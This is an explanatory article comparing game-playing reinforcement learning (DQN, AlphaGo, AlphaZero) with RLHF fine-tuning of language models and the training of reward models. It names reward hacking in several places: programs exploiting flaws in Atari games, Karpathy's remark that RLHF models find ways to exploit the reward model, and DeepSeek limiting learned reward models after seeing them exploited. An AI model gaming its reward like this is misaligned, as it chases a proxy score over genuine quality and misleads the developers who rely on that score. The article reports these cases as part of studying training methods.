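# Fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning from a learned reward model, compared with reinforcement learning on games

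## How reinforcement learning works when a game keeps the score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Much of the method's fame comes from games, which already supply a reward by counting points or declaring a winner. AI developers now use methods from the same family to fine-tune language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Because no game supplies the reward for a language model, developers train a second network, the reward model, on human judgements and use its output as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it became widely known with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The vocabulary of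 RLHF is older than ChatGPT and is easiest to learn from games.

### The vocabulary, in Breakout and in Go

In Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each broken brick adds to the score. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins.

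A state is the situation in which the program has to choose. In Go, it consists of the stones on the board and whose turn it is. A single Breakout screen is not quite enough, because it shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) therefore defines the state as the whole sequence of images and actions so far. An action is one choice, such as a joystick position or a point on which to place a stone. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each possible action a probability. An episode is one complete attempt, here a game played to its end.

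The reward in Breakout is the change in score after each action. In Go it is zero after every move but the last, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. What the program tries to make large is the return, which adds up the rewards from the present moment onwards:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, February 2015) set it to 0.99, so a point arriving a hundred steps from now counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of a point. The Go programs described below use no discount, so a win is worth the same after 120 moves as after 250.

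A value function predicts the return from a given state. In the Breakout program of 2015, for example, the predicted value was about 17 while the ball was hitting the lowest row of bricks. It rose to about 21 when the ball was about to break through the wall, before any extra points had been scored, and passed 23 once the ball was through and could clear bricks by bouncing along the top. In Go the value runs from −1 to +1, and a value of 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1). Good predictions matter because reward often comes late. In some Atari games, an action may not affect the score until thousands of steps later.

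### DQN: from the screen to the joystick

Both Atari papers came from DeepMind, a London company, which named its program DQN, for deep Q-network. Q(s, a) is the standard symbol for an action value, which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. DQN is a neural network that estimates this value for every joystick action at once.

The network begins with random weights. The emulator, a program that imitates the console, outputs a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. A preprocessing step turns the image grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 and stacks it with the three previous images so that the input shows motion. The network then outputs one estimate for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 of them. With probability ε, the program takes a random action; otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimate. The random actions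 are included because a program that always took the action with the highest estimate would rarely discover a better one. ε falls from 1 (entirely random play) to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays there.

The emulator repeats the chosen action for four frames and returns a new image and the change in score. (The 2013 experiments used three frames for Space Invaders, because its lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth frame.) The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory, which keeps the most recent million frames.

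At each update, the program trains on 32 old records drawn at random from its memory. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trained on them in order would keep adapting to whatever was on the screen at that moment. Random draws break up this correlation and let the program use each record many times. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched the memory off.

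For each record the program computes a target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the episode ended at that step, the target y is r alone. The program then changes the network's weights to reduce the squared gap (y − Q(s, a))².

This example uses invented numbers in the range of the Breakout values above. In one record the paddle moved left and the ball broke a brick, so r = 1. The network currently estimates the value of "left" in that state at 17.9 and the value of the best action in the next state at 17.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 17.5 = 18.325, which exceeds the estimate by 0.425, so the update pushes the estimate upwards. If the program kept its estimates in a table and moved a tenth of the way at each update, the entry would go from 17.9 to 17.9425. A network uses the same weights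 for every state, so changing them also moves the estimates for similar screens.

Repeated updates raise the values of the steps that led to a reward. The step before the brick broke had no reward, but its target includes 0.99 times the value of the state that followed. Once that value rises, further updates raise the value of the earlier step, then the one before it, and so on back to the paddle movement that sent the ball toward the brick.

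A weakness of this arrangement is that the network supplies its own targets. Raising the estimate for one state often raises the estimate for the next state too, which raises the target, so the estimates can oscillate or diverge. In the 2015 version, Mnih and colleagues computed targets from a frozen copy of the network that they updated only at intervals. They also limited the error in each update to between −1 and 1.

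They also changed the reward during training, counting every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, because scores differ enormously in scale from one Atari game to another. This let them use the same settings for every game, but the program could not tell a large gain from a small one. They used the real score for the final tests.

The 2013 program averaged 168 points in Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human and 1.2 for random play. In Seaquest it scored 1,705, compared with the human's 28,010. By 2015 a single design, DQN, trained separately on each game, scored more than 75% as high as a professional tester in 29 of 49 games. The paper reporting this treated 75% as the threshold for play broadly comparable with a human's. In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball up behind it. It failed at games that require long plans, such as Montezuma's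 Revenge. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits a 2020 paper with success across 57 Atari games, so the difficulty was a limitation of DQN and its contemporaries rather than of reinforcement learning itself.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero: from the final result back to the moves

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program can't try every continuation. The only reward comes at the end of the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo dealt with this by combining several networks with a search, rather than using DQN's update.

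In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network to predict strong human players' moves. It predicted the right move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen before. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Policy-gradient updates, which developers also apply to language models, made the copy's moves more probable when it won and less probable when it lost. The copy, now trained to win rather than only to agree with experts, beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

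A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a position. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, and a network trained on complete human games memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore generated millions of self-play games and took just one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

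During a game, AlphaGo uses these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down a tree of continuations, choosing at every step the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is the move's average result in earlier simulations. The other is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. For a move with P = 0.4, P/(1 + N) falls from 0.4 before the first visit to 0.04 after nine, so whether the search chooses the move again depends more on its average result. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program evaluates it by averaging the value network's prediction with the outcome of a fast game played from there to the end, then updates the average results of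 the moves that led there. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, by five games to none.

A successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the human games and learned Go from self-play alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, generalised that program into AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero has one network with two outputs: p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the result. It starts from random weights. For each move of a self-play game it runs 800 simulations and selects its move in proportion to how often the search visited each candidate, with some added noise so that it keeps trying unusual ones. When the game ends, the rules supply the result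 z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then minimises

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

In an example position with three plausible moves, the network gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and predicts a result of v = 0.2. The look-ahead search devotes 480, 240 and 80 of its 800 simulations to them, so π is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The player wins, so the squared term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the update raises v. The middle term is about 1.09. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares, so the update shifts probability from the second move to the first. The network thus learns from the search, without any human games, and a better network improves the next search.

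AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, and lost none of 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

### How much experience they needed

The original papers give the following amounts. The figure for AlphaGo's policy is a multiplication, 10,000 batches of 128 games.

| System | Experience in training | Source |
|---|---|---|
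| DQN, 2013 | 10 million frames | Mnih and colleagues |
| DQN, 2015 | 50 million frames, about 38 days of play | Mnih and colleagues |
| AlphaGo | 29.4 million positions from 160,000 human games; 1.28 million self-play games for the policy; over 30 million more for the value network | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million self-play games in 34 hours | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million self-play games in 9 hours | Silver and colleagues |
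| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million self-play games in 12 hours | Silver and colleagues |

The figure of 38 days is presumably based on counting one frame for every four shown on screen, since the program held each action for four screen frames. At the console's 60 images a second, fifty million screen frames would last less than ten days. The human tester in the same paper practised each game for about two hours, roughly 1/450 of the program's 38 days. The gap is wider in Go, where a person playing ten games a day would need about 5,750 years to play 21 million games. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games in parallel, finishing about 170 games of Go per second.

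### What the games supplied

Collecting experience on this scale is practical only when each piece of it takes few resources, as it did in these games. AlphaZero had the exact rules as code, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves, detect the end of a game and score it, so no person had to judge any of the 21 million games of Go. DQN had no access to the rules, but the emulator enforced them exactly. Both kinds of program could start a new game as often as the hardware allowed, and a lost game used up only computation.

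The score was also hard to corrupt. Placing a stone or moving the joystick cannot change how the program counts points, and it scores the ten-millionth game by the same rules as the first. However, in their Atari work, Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier evolutionary method that trained repeatedly on identical runs of a game and found ways to exploit design flaws in several of the games. The programs counted those points correctly, but the designers had presumably wanted to reward something else. So a game's score usually, but not always, measures what people mean by playing well.

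Finally, a program can learn from the results of even random play. Random play earns an average of 1.2 points in Breakout and 157 in Q\*bert, and when two random players play Go, one of them wins. DQN and AlphaZero could therefore start from random play. AlphaGo got a head start by learning from human games, but AlphaZero later learned Go without them.

### The language model before reinforcement learning

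Reinforcement learning on language has to begin with a model that can already write. A program that strung words together at random would practically never produce a sensible paragraph, so there would be nothing worth rewarding.

A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a short string, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Developers fix the list of tokens in advance, and it typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, feeds the result back into the model and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. The starting text is the prompt, and the generated text is the completion. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,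 each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

The model learns language during pretraining. Developers train it to predict each next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, the loss for that token is 2.30. If the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct tokens.

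A model that has only been pretrained continues documents rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reply instead. Developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or by another model, and train the model on them with the same loss as in pretraining, usually counting only the answer tokens.

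In AlphaGo's first stage, the policy network learned to give a high probability to the expert's move, as a fine-tuned model learns to give a high probability to the example answer. Imitation is limited in both cases because it raises the probability of what the expert did without showing how good the alternatives would have been. Silver and colleagues got past that limit in Go by then having the network play games and learn from its wins and losses.

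The vocabulary of games carries over fairly directly to that next step. The language model is the policy, and an episode is one complete answer to a prompt. If each token counts as a step, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so it is more predictable than in an Atari emulator or in play against a Go opponent. Many implementations instead treat the whole completion as a single action and the prompt as the state, as Lambert explains. They set the discount to 1 because the completed answer is what matters. Most writing tasks, however, have no program that can score the answer to provide a reward.

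## Why a game score or a win has no counterpart in language

AlphaZero combines a rule that scores finished games, a trained network and a learning method, and the remark that game-playing AI "does not transfer" to language can refer to any of the three. It is largely true that no program scores an essay as an emulator scores Breakout. The networks in DQN and AlphaZero learned nothing useful for writing, but the same isn't true of a language model that learns to play games. Tree search has proved hard to reuse for text, while policy-gradient learning works on text much as it does in Go.

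### The reward: what happens when a program scores a summary

Suppose a language model has summarised a long post from an internet forum. A program can count the words in the summary, check the spelling and check whether each name occurs in the post, but it has no rule for deciding whether the summary kept the important information. A program can score Breakout by counting points because the game's rules define what a point is. Nobody has written rules that define a good summary in the same way.

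Researchers who needed an automatic score have often used ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, meaning a summary of the same text that a person wrote. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, is a fraction:

ROUGE-1 = (words of the reference that also appear in the summary) / (words in the reference)

Other versions count pairs of adjacent words or longer sequences. Suppose the reference is "The man lost his keys at the beach", which has eight words. The summary "The man found his keys at the beach" contains seven of them and scores 0.875, although it reports the opposite. "He dropped his keys somewhere near the sea" is roughly right but scores 0.375, because it contains only "his", "keys" and "the". Counting adjacent pairs widens the gap, because the first summary matches five of the seven pairs and the second matches one.

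In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and paid labellers to pick the better of two summaries of the same post. They then checked how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary the labeller had picked. Guessing would match half the time. On pairs from models that had only imitated human summaries, ROUGE matched the labellers about 57% of the time. On pairs from a model trained with RLHF, whose summaries people liked better, the figure fell to about 50%. ROUGE was therefore slightly informative about mediocre summaries but almost useless for good ones, where a developer trying to improve the model further would need it. The team's reward models, which had learned from labellers' choices, still matched them 62% of the time.

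A likely reason for the fall is that weaker models sometimes miss the subject of a post, and a summary on the wrong subject shares few words with the reference. Once every summary covers the main points, differences in word overlap mostly reflect phrasing.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when ROUGE becomes the target. They drew N summaries of each post from a model, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and asked labellers to compare it with the reference. As they increased N, and so optimized more strongly for the score, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, selects outputs without changing the model, so it isn't a direct test of reinforcement learning on ROUGE. However, they cite an earlier study in which Paulus, Xiong and Socher did use reinforcement learning and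 also noted that a higher ROUGE score doesn't consistently mean a better summary.

ROUGE is also limited because the summary with the highest possible score is a copy of the reference. Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger RLHF model to the references about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. On this dataset, a model with a perfect ROUGE score would therefore produce summaries that people liked less. In Go, by contrast, AlphaZero gets +1 for a win even if no human would have played the same moves.

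*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that a second language model can reliably score a short answer by comparing it with a known correct one, but that this approach extends poorly to open-ended and long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions to the lack of a game-like score, since a program can compare a final answer with a key or run tests on code, but there is no such key for advice, summaries or jokes.

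That leaves people as the source of the reward, and people are slow and don't fully agree. On a subset of the Reddit comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Two copies of a game emulator would always give the same score for the same play. The dataset holds 64,832 comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labellers' time for the training set. AlphaZero finished and scored about 170 games of Go a second, or 64,832 games in under seven minutes.

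### The trained network: from Atari agents to language models that play

DQN's network turns screen images into values for joystick actions, so it can't take in a sentence or produce a word. A developer could replace the first and last layers, but the weights in between would still hold what the network learned about balls, paddles and bricks. Mnih and colleagues didn't reuse those weights even for other Atari games, but trained a new network for each one. AlphaZero's network is just as specialised, with its inputs and outputs tied to the squares or points of a board.

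When a language model plays a game, it reads the position as text, writes out some reasoning and names a move. Training on the game's rewards then adjusts the same weights that the model uses to answer questions, so it could in principle improve or damage the model's other abilities.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a negotiation game. One language model plays both sides of each game. A program reads the move from the model's text, updates the game and awards +1, 0 or −1 at the end. A policy-gradient update then makes the winner's text more probable and the loser's less probable.

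The two sides don't always have equal chances, so the method keeps a separate running average of results for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward. If the player who moves first in noughts and crosses averages +0.3, a draw counts as about −0.3 for that player and +0.3 for the opponent. Without this subtraction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

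After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), mostly in mathematics and science. None of the questions had appeared in the game training. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores in per cent. "Base" marks a model that has not been trained to follow instructions.

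| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of ten points from such simple games is surprising, but the table shows that imitation alone accounts for more than half of the gain in both Qwen models. The two models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions or to reason gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Qwen3-4B-Base could already solve 73.4% of the problems in MATH500, one of the eight benchmarks, before it played any games. Noughts and crosses can't have taught the model algebra, so it seems more likely that the games gave it practice in using what it had learned in pretraining.

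Some of that practice may simply be in formatting. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiments put their moves in a box, a notation maths benchmarks also commonly use for final answers, so a model that learned to finish with a boxed move might lose fewer marks for unreadable answers. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training against an opponent that moved at random also involved boxed moves and didn't improve reasoning. Training against a fixed language model helped, but less than self-play did. The researchers prefer the explanation that habits of reasoning carry over. Another language model, GPT-4.1, classified samples of the trained model's work and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late games and 71% of maths solutions, but expected-value calculations in 78% of games and only 28% of solutions. These frequencies are consistent with the explanation but don't establish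 that the habits came from the games or caused the higher scores.

The training itself can also contain mathematics. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained a model that accepts images and text on the arcade game Snake and on a puzzle about rotated objects. They report higher scores on visual maths problems, although the model saw no equations or worked solutions during this training. The Snake prompts did, however, include mathematical advice written by GPT-4o, such as calculating distances along the grid to find the nearest apple. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) makes a related criticism of Enigmata, an earlier project that mixed maths problems into its puzzle training. The paper therefore describes a model fine-tuned only on logic puzzles, and reports that its results on hard maths still improved.

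Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, compared games with the more usual training material. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, another on 100 maths problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested the original and all three copies on 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks. The original model solved 56.0% of the puzzles, the copy trained on programming 59.0%, the one trained on maths 62.3% and the one trained on games 63.5%.

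The games-trained model's lead over the maths-trained model is small and depends on the limit on answer length, which was about 32,000 tokens for those figures. With limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens the maths-trained model was ahead, and at 16,000 the difference was inconclusive. Each model was trained only once, so another run might reverse the order. The comparison may also favour games because the maths-trained model trained repeatedly on the same 100 problems, whereas each game could generate new starting positions.

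Part of the improvement over the original model probably comes from shorter answers. The original reached the 32,000-token limit in 22.6% of its attempts, and the game-trained copy in only 6.5%. An answer cut off in the middle of its reasoning is usually wrong, so a model can gain several points by learning to finish, without reasoning any better. Training on maths and programming also led to fewer cut-off answers, so this effect alone doesn't explain the differences between the three copies.

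Creus Castanyer and colleagues found little improvement outside Reasoning Gym. The score on competition mathematics went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On two sets of real software repairs, one score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% and the other rose from 8.0% to 8.9%, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Transfer between games is also uneven. When Xie and colleagues tried their model on seven Atari games it had never played, its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pacman accounted for 700 of the 998 points gained, and the Breakout score dropped from 9 to 0.

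Other papers also report mixed results. In *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on self-play, training on several games gave the best result on six of nine benchmarks when compared with training on a single game. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) takes a "conditional view" of transfer. It reports that one small base model raised its win rate in unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%, but that a larger model that already reasoned at length had little room left to improve in mathematics. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers still disagree about how far reinforcement learning improves a model outside the tasks it trained on.

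On balance, playing games can improve a language model's reasoning, most clearly when the model has had little tuning. The skill comes largely from earlier training on text, which Atari agents don't have. These experiments mainly measured answers that a program can mark. They provide no evidence that playing games makes a model write better summaries or give better advice, so training for those tasks still needs a reward that reflects their quality.

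### The method: tree search and policy gradients

The usual explanation for why Go methods struggle with text is the number of possible texts. A game of Go, with about 250 legal moves at each turn and 150 turns, can proceed in roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, ways. There are fewer possible texts of 48 tokens, the upper limit for the Reddit summaries. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 100,000⁴⁸, or 10²⁴⁰, of them. For an answer of 500 tokens the figure is 10²⁵⁰⁰, and the reasoning models described below can write tens of thousands of tokens.

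The size of the search space can't be the whole problem, since Go has about 10³⁶⁰ possible games, far too many to search exhaustively, and AlphaZero copes with it. Its 800 simulations per move amount to about three for each legal move, and its network directs them to the promising ones. Spread over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 800 simulations would reach fewer than one token in a hundred. A search could consider only the few tokens to which the language model assigns most of the probability, but these are often words like "so" and "therefore", and choosing between them hardly changes the argument, whereas each move in Go changes the position. A useful search over text has to compare larger steps, such as alternative ways to begin a proof, and text has no rule that marks where such a step begins and ends.

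An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes DeepSeek's attempt to use a method similar to AlphaZero's cycle of search and training. The researchers prompted their model to mark separate reasoning steps with tags. A tree search then looked for answers to a set of questions, guided by a value network that estimated how promising each partial solution was. The researchers trained both the language model and the value network on the answers the search found, then repeated the process.

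The cycle didn't work. To keep the tree manageable, the researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions and miss better ones. The value network was a greater difficulty because it guided every step, so its errors affected all the search's results. The researchers found it hard to train one that could evaluate partial solutions precisely enough. A partial solution is harder to evaluate than a Go position in at least one respect, because a promising start can fail through one wrong line much later.

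DeepSeek gives no figures for these experiments in the appendix and warns against concluding that the approach can't work. It found that tree search can still improve answers after training when a ready-made value network guides it, but using the search to improve the model itself over repeated rounds failed. *DeepSearch* (2025), by other researchers, builds tree search into training by treating each block of 256 tokens as one move. A solution of up to 16,384 tokens then takes at most 64 moves, fewer than a typical game of Go. Longer blocks make the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution.

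Policy-gradient learning, which AlphaGo's designers used before they added the search, avoids most of these difficulties. It needs only a score for each complete output, not a search tree or a way to divide the text into meaningful steps. Liu and colleagues used the same principle for their language games, and Stiennon and colleagues used it with scores from a reward model. DeepSeek also adopted it after abandoning the tree search. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

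The reinforcement learning update is the same whether the reward comes from the rules of Go or from a flawed model of human preferences, so it can't correct a poor reward.

### Karpathy's objection: training AlphaGo on opinions

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, argued that RLHF is "just barely RL". According to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*, he imagined that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo by RLHF. People would choose which of two board positions they preferred. After about 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate their choices, and reinforcement learning would steer the program towards positions that the reward model scored highly.

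Such a program would learn to reach positions that look good to people, but a position can look good and still be lost. The reward model would also make mistakes on unusual positions, and training to raise the score would push the program toward those positions. In the passage that Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes on his blog, Karpathy calls the reward model for language "just a vibe check" and says developers can't run RLHF for long before the model finds ways to exploit it. AlphaGo could train for as long as its designers liked, because winning more games always meant playing better. Karpathy's examples of tasks without an objective reward are summarising an article, answering a vague question about a software installation, telling a joke and rewriting a Java program in Python.

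The comparison with Go is most convincing for tasks that have a correct result people can misjudge. Every finished game of Go has a winner, whatever the spectators think. Karpathy's examples differ on this point. A program rewritten in Python either behaves like the original or doesn't, and tests can reveal at least some of the differences. A joke is funny if people find it funny, so there is no separate result for them to misjudge. Summaries fall in between. A labeller may overlook a false statement, but whether a summary picked out what matters depends on its readers. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing the best possible summaries by their own judgement. Even when human judgement is the standard, the reward model is a proxy for it, because it learns from a limited number of choices by particular people.

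A model trained on people's opinions can do better than the people who wrote its examples. Labellers preferred the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' smaller RLHF model to the human references 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate such references, the figure was 43%. People can often recognise a better summary than they would have written, so their comparisons contain information that their own writing lacks. A Go program trained on the preferences of strong players might likewise become good, but it would presumably stop improving at about the point where those players could no longer tell which position was better, well short of AlphaZero's strength.

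Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated true reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. About five months later, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes large-scale training with rewards for correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic. A program can check answers in these areas, so the result narrows his claim without refuting it. DeepSeek's experience with learned reward models supports him. The company used none for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them. It did use one for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, after finding that longer use could lead to the same exploitation.

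### Atari, Go and language compared

In this table, the ceiling is whatever ultimately limits the policy's improvement, and the language column describes writing tasks with a learned reward.

| | Atari | Go | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Change in score after each action | Win or loss at the end | Reward model's score for the finished text |
| Simulator | Emulator, exact | Rules as code, exact | Adding a token is exact, but no program reproduces the reader's judgement |
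| Actions | 4 to 18 joystick choices | About 250 legal moves | Tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens |
| Episode length | Up to thousands of actions | About 150 moves | From under 50 tokens for a short summary to thousands for a long answer |
| Starting policy | Random | Random (AlphaZero) or imitation of human games (AlphaGo) | Pretrained language model, usually fine-tuned on example answers |
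| Ceiling | Highest score the game allows | Perfect play | Point at which a higher reward stops meaning better text |

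## Training a reward model on human comparisons

Reward models for language descend from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the real reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better clip. A network learned to predict these choices, and its output replaced the real reward in training. Each choice took three to five seconds, and an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

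The reward model is necessary because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can give. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each policy generated two million completions during training, and the reward model scored all of them. The researchers collected about 60,000 human labels for summarisation and as few as 5,000 for simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone.

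### From prompts to scores

The developer first chooses prompts that resemble those the policy will later receive. Stiennon and colleagues began with about three million Reddit posts, filtered them by topic and by the length of the original summary, and kept 123,169. They set aside about 5% of these for validation.

Language models then generate several completions for each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries from the current policy, the model it started from and several other models, along with human-written ones. The choice of models matters because a reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, and the policy's output changes during reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept collecting labels while they trained their summarisation policy, and retrained the reward model 19 times. Labellers preferred this policy's summaries to those of a policy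 whose reward model was trained only on the original model's summaries 71% of the time. On the simpler style tasks, collecting labels during training made no clear difference.

Next, a person reads the prompt and the completions and picks the best one. Stiennon and colleagues showed two summaries at a time. Ziegler and colleagues showed four completions, to get more information from each prompt a labeller read. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person chose the second answer. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen completion and the rejected one, but not whether the person cared about the name, the extra detail or the caution,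 so the reward model has to learn this from many such choices.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a different last layer. For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), which its last layer converts into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The developer replaces that layer with one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a single score. A language model processes text from left to right, so the new layer uses the last token's list, the only one based on the whole prompt and completion. The new layer starts with random weights, but 60,000 comparisons can be enough to train the reward model because the rest of the network already represents what the text means. They would be far too few to train it from scratch.

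To fit the model, the developer has it score the chosen and rejected completions separately, computes a loss from the two scores and adjusts all the weights. According to Lambert's *RLHF Book*, developers most commonly go through the data only once, since further passes risk memorising it. AlphaGo's value network, which also outputs a single number, memorised its data when trained on many positions from the same human games. However, when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models under controlled conditions for *RewardBench 2*, eight of their best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

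Finally, the developer puts the scores on a convenient scale. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted them to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's completions. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs to average 0 on the human-written summaries, so a positive score means that the reward model rates a summary above a typical human-written one.

### Why people compare rather than grade

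A labeller could instead score each completion out of ten, which would make training simpler. Ziegler and colleagues asked for scores in early experiments and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some tasks and just as useful for learning people's preferences.

Marks are inconsistent partly because an "8 out of 10" has no fixed meaning, as *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, points out. A strict labeller's 6 may express the same opinion as a generous labeller's 8, and a mediocre answer to a difficult prompt may get a higher mark than a good answer to an easy one. In a comparison, the same person judges both completions of the same prompt, so differences in strictness and difficulty largely cancel out.

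The drawback of comparisons is that they record which completion a person preferred but not by how much. A summary rejected for a clumsy phrase gets the same label as one rejected for an invented death. The reward model can infer the size of a difference only from how often people prefer one kind of completion to another. If people reject summaries with invented events 95% of the time and clumsy ones 60% of the time, invented events should lower the score more.

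### The Bradley-Terry loss

The formula that connects frequencies to scores comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A network's output can be negative, so reward models output r = log p instead, which makes p = exp(r). Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

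P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

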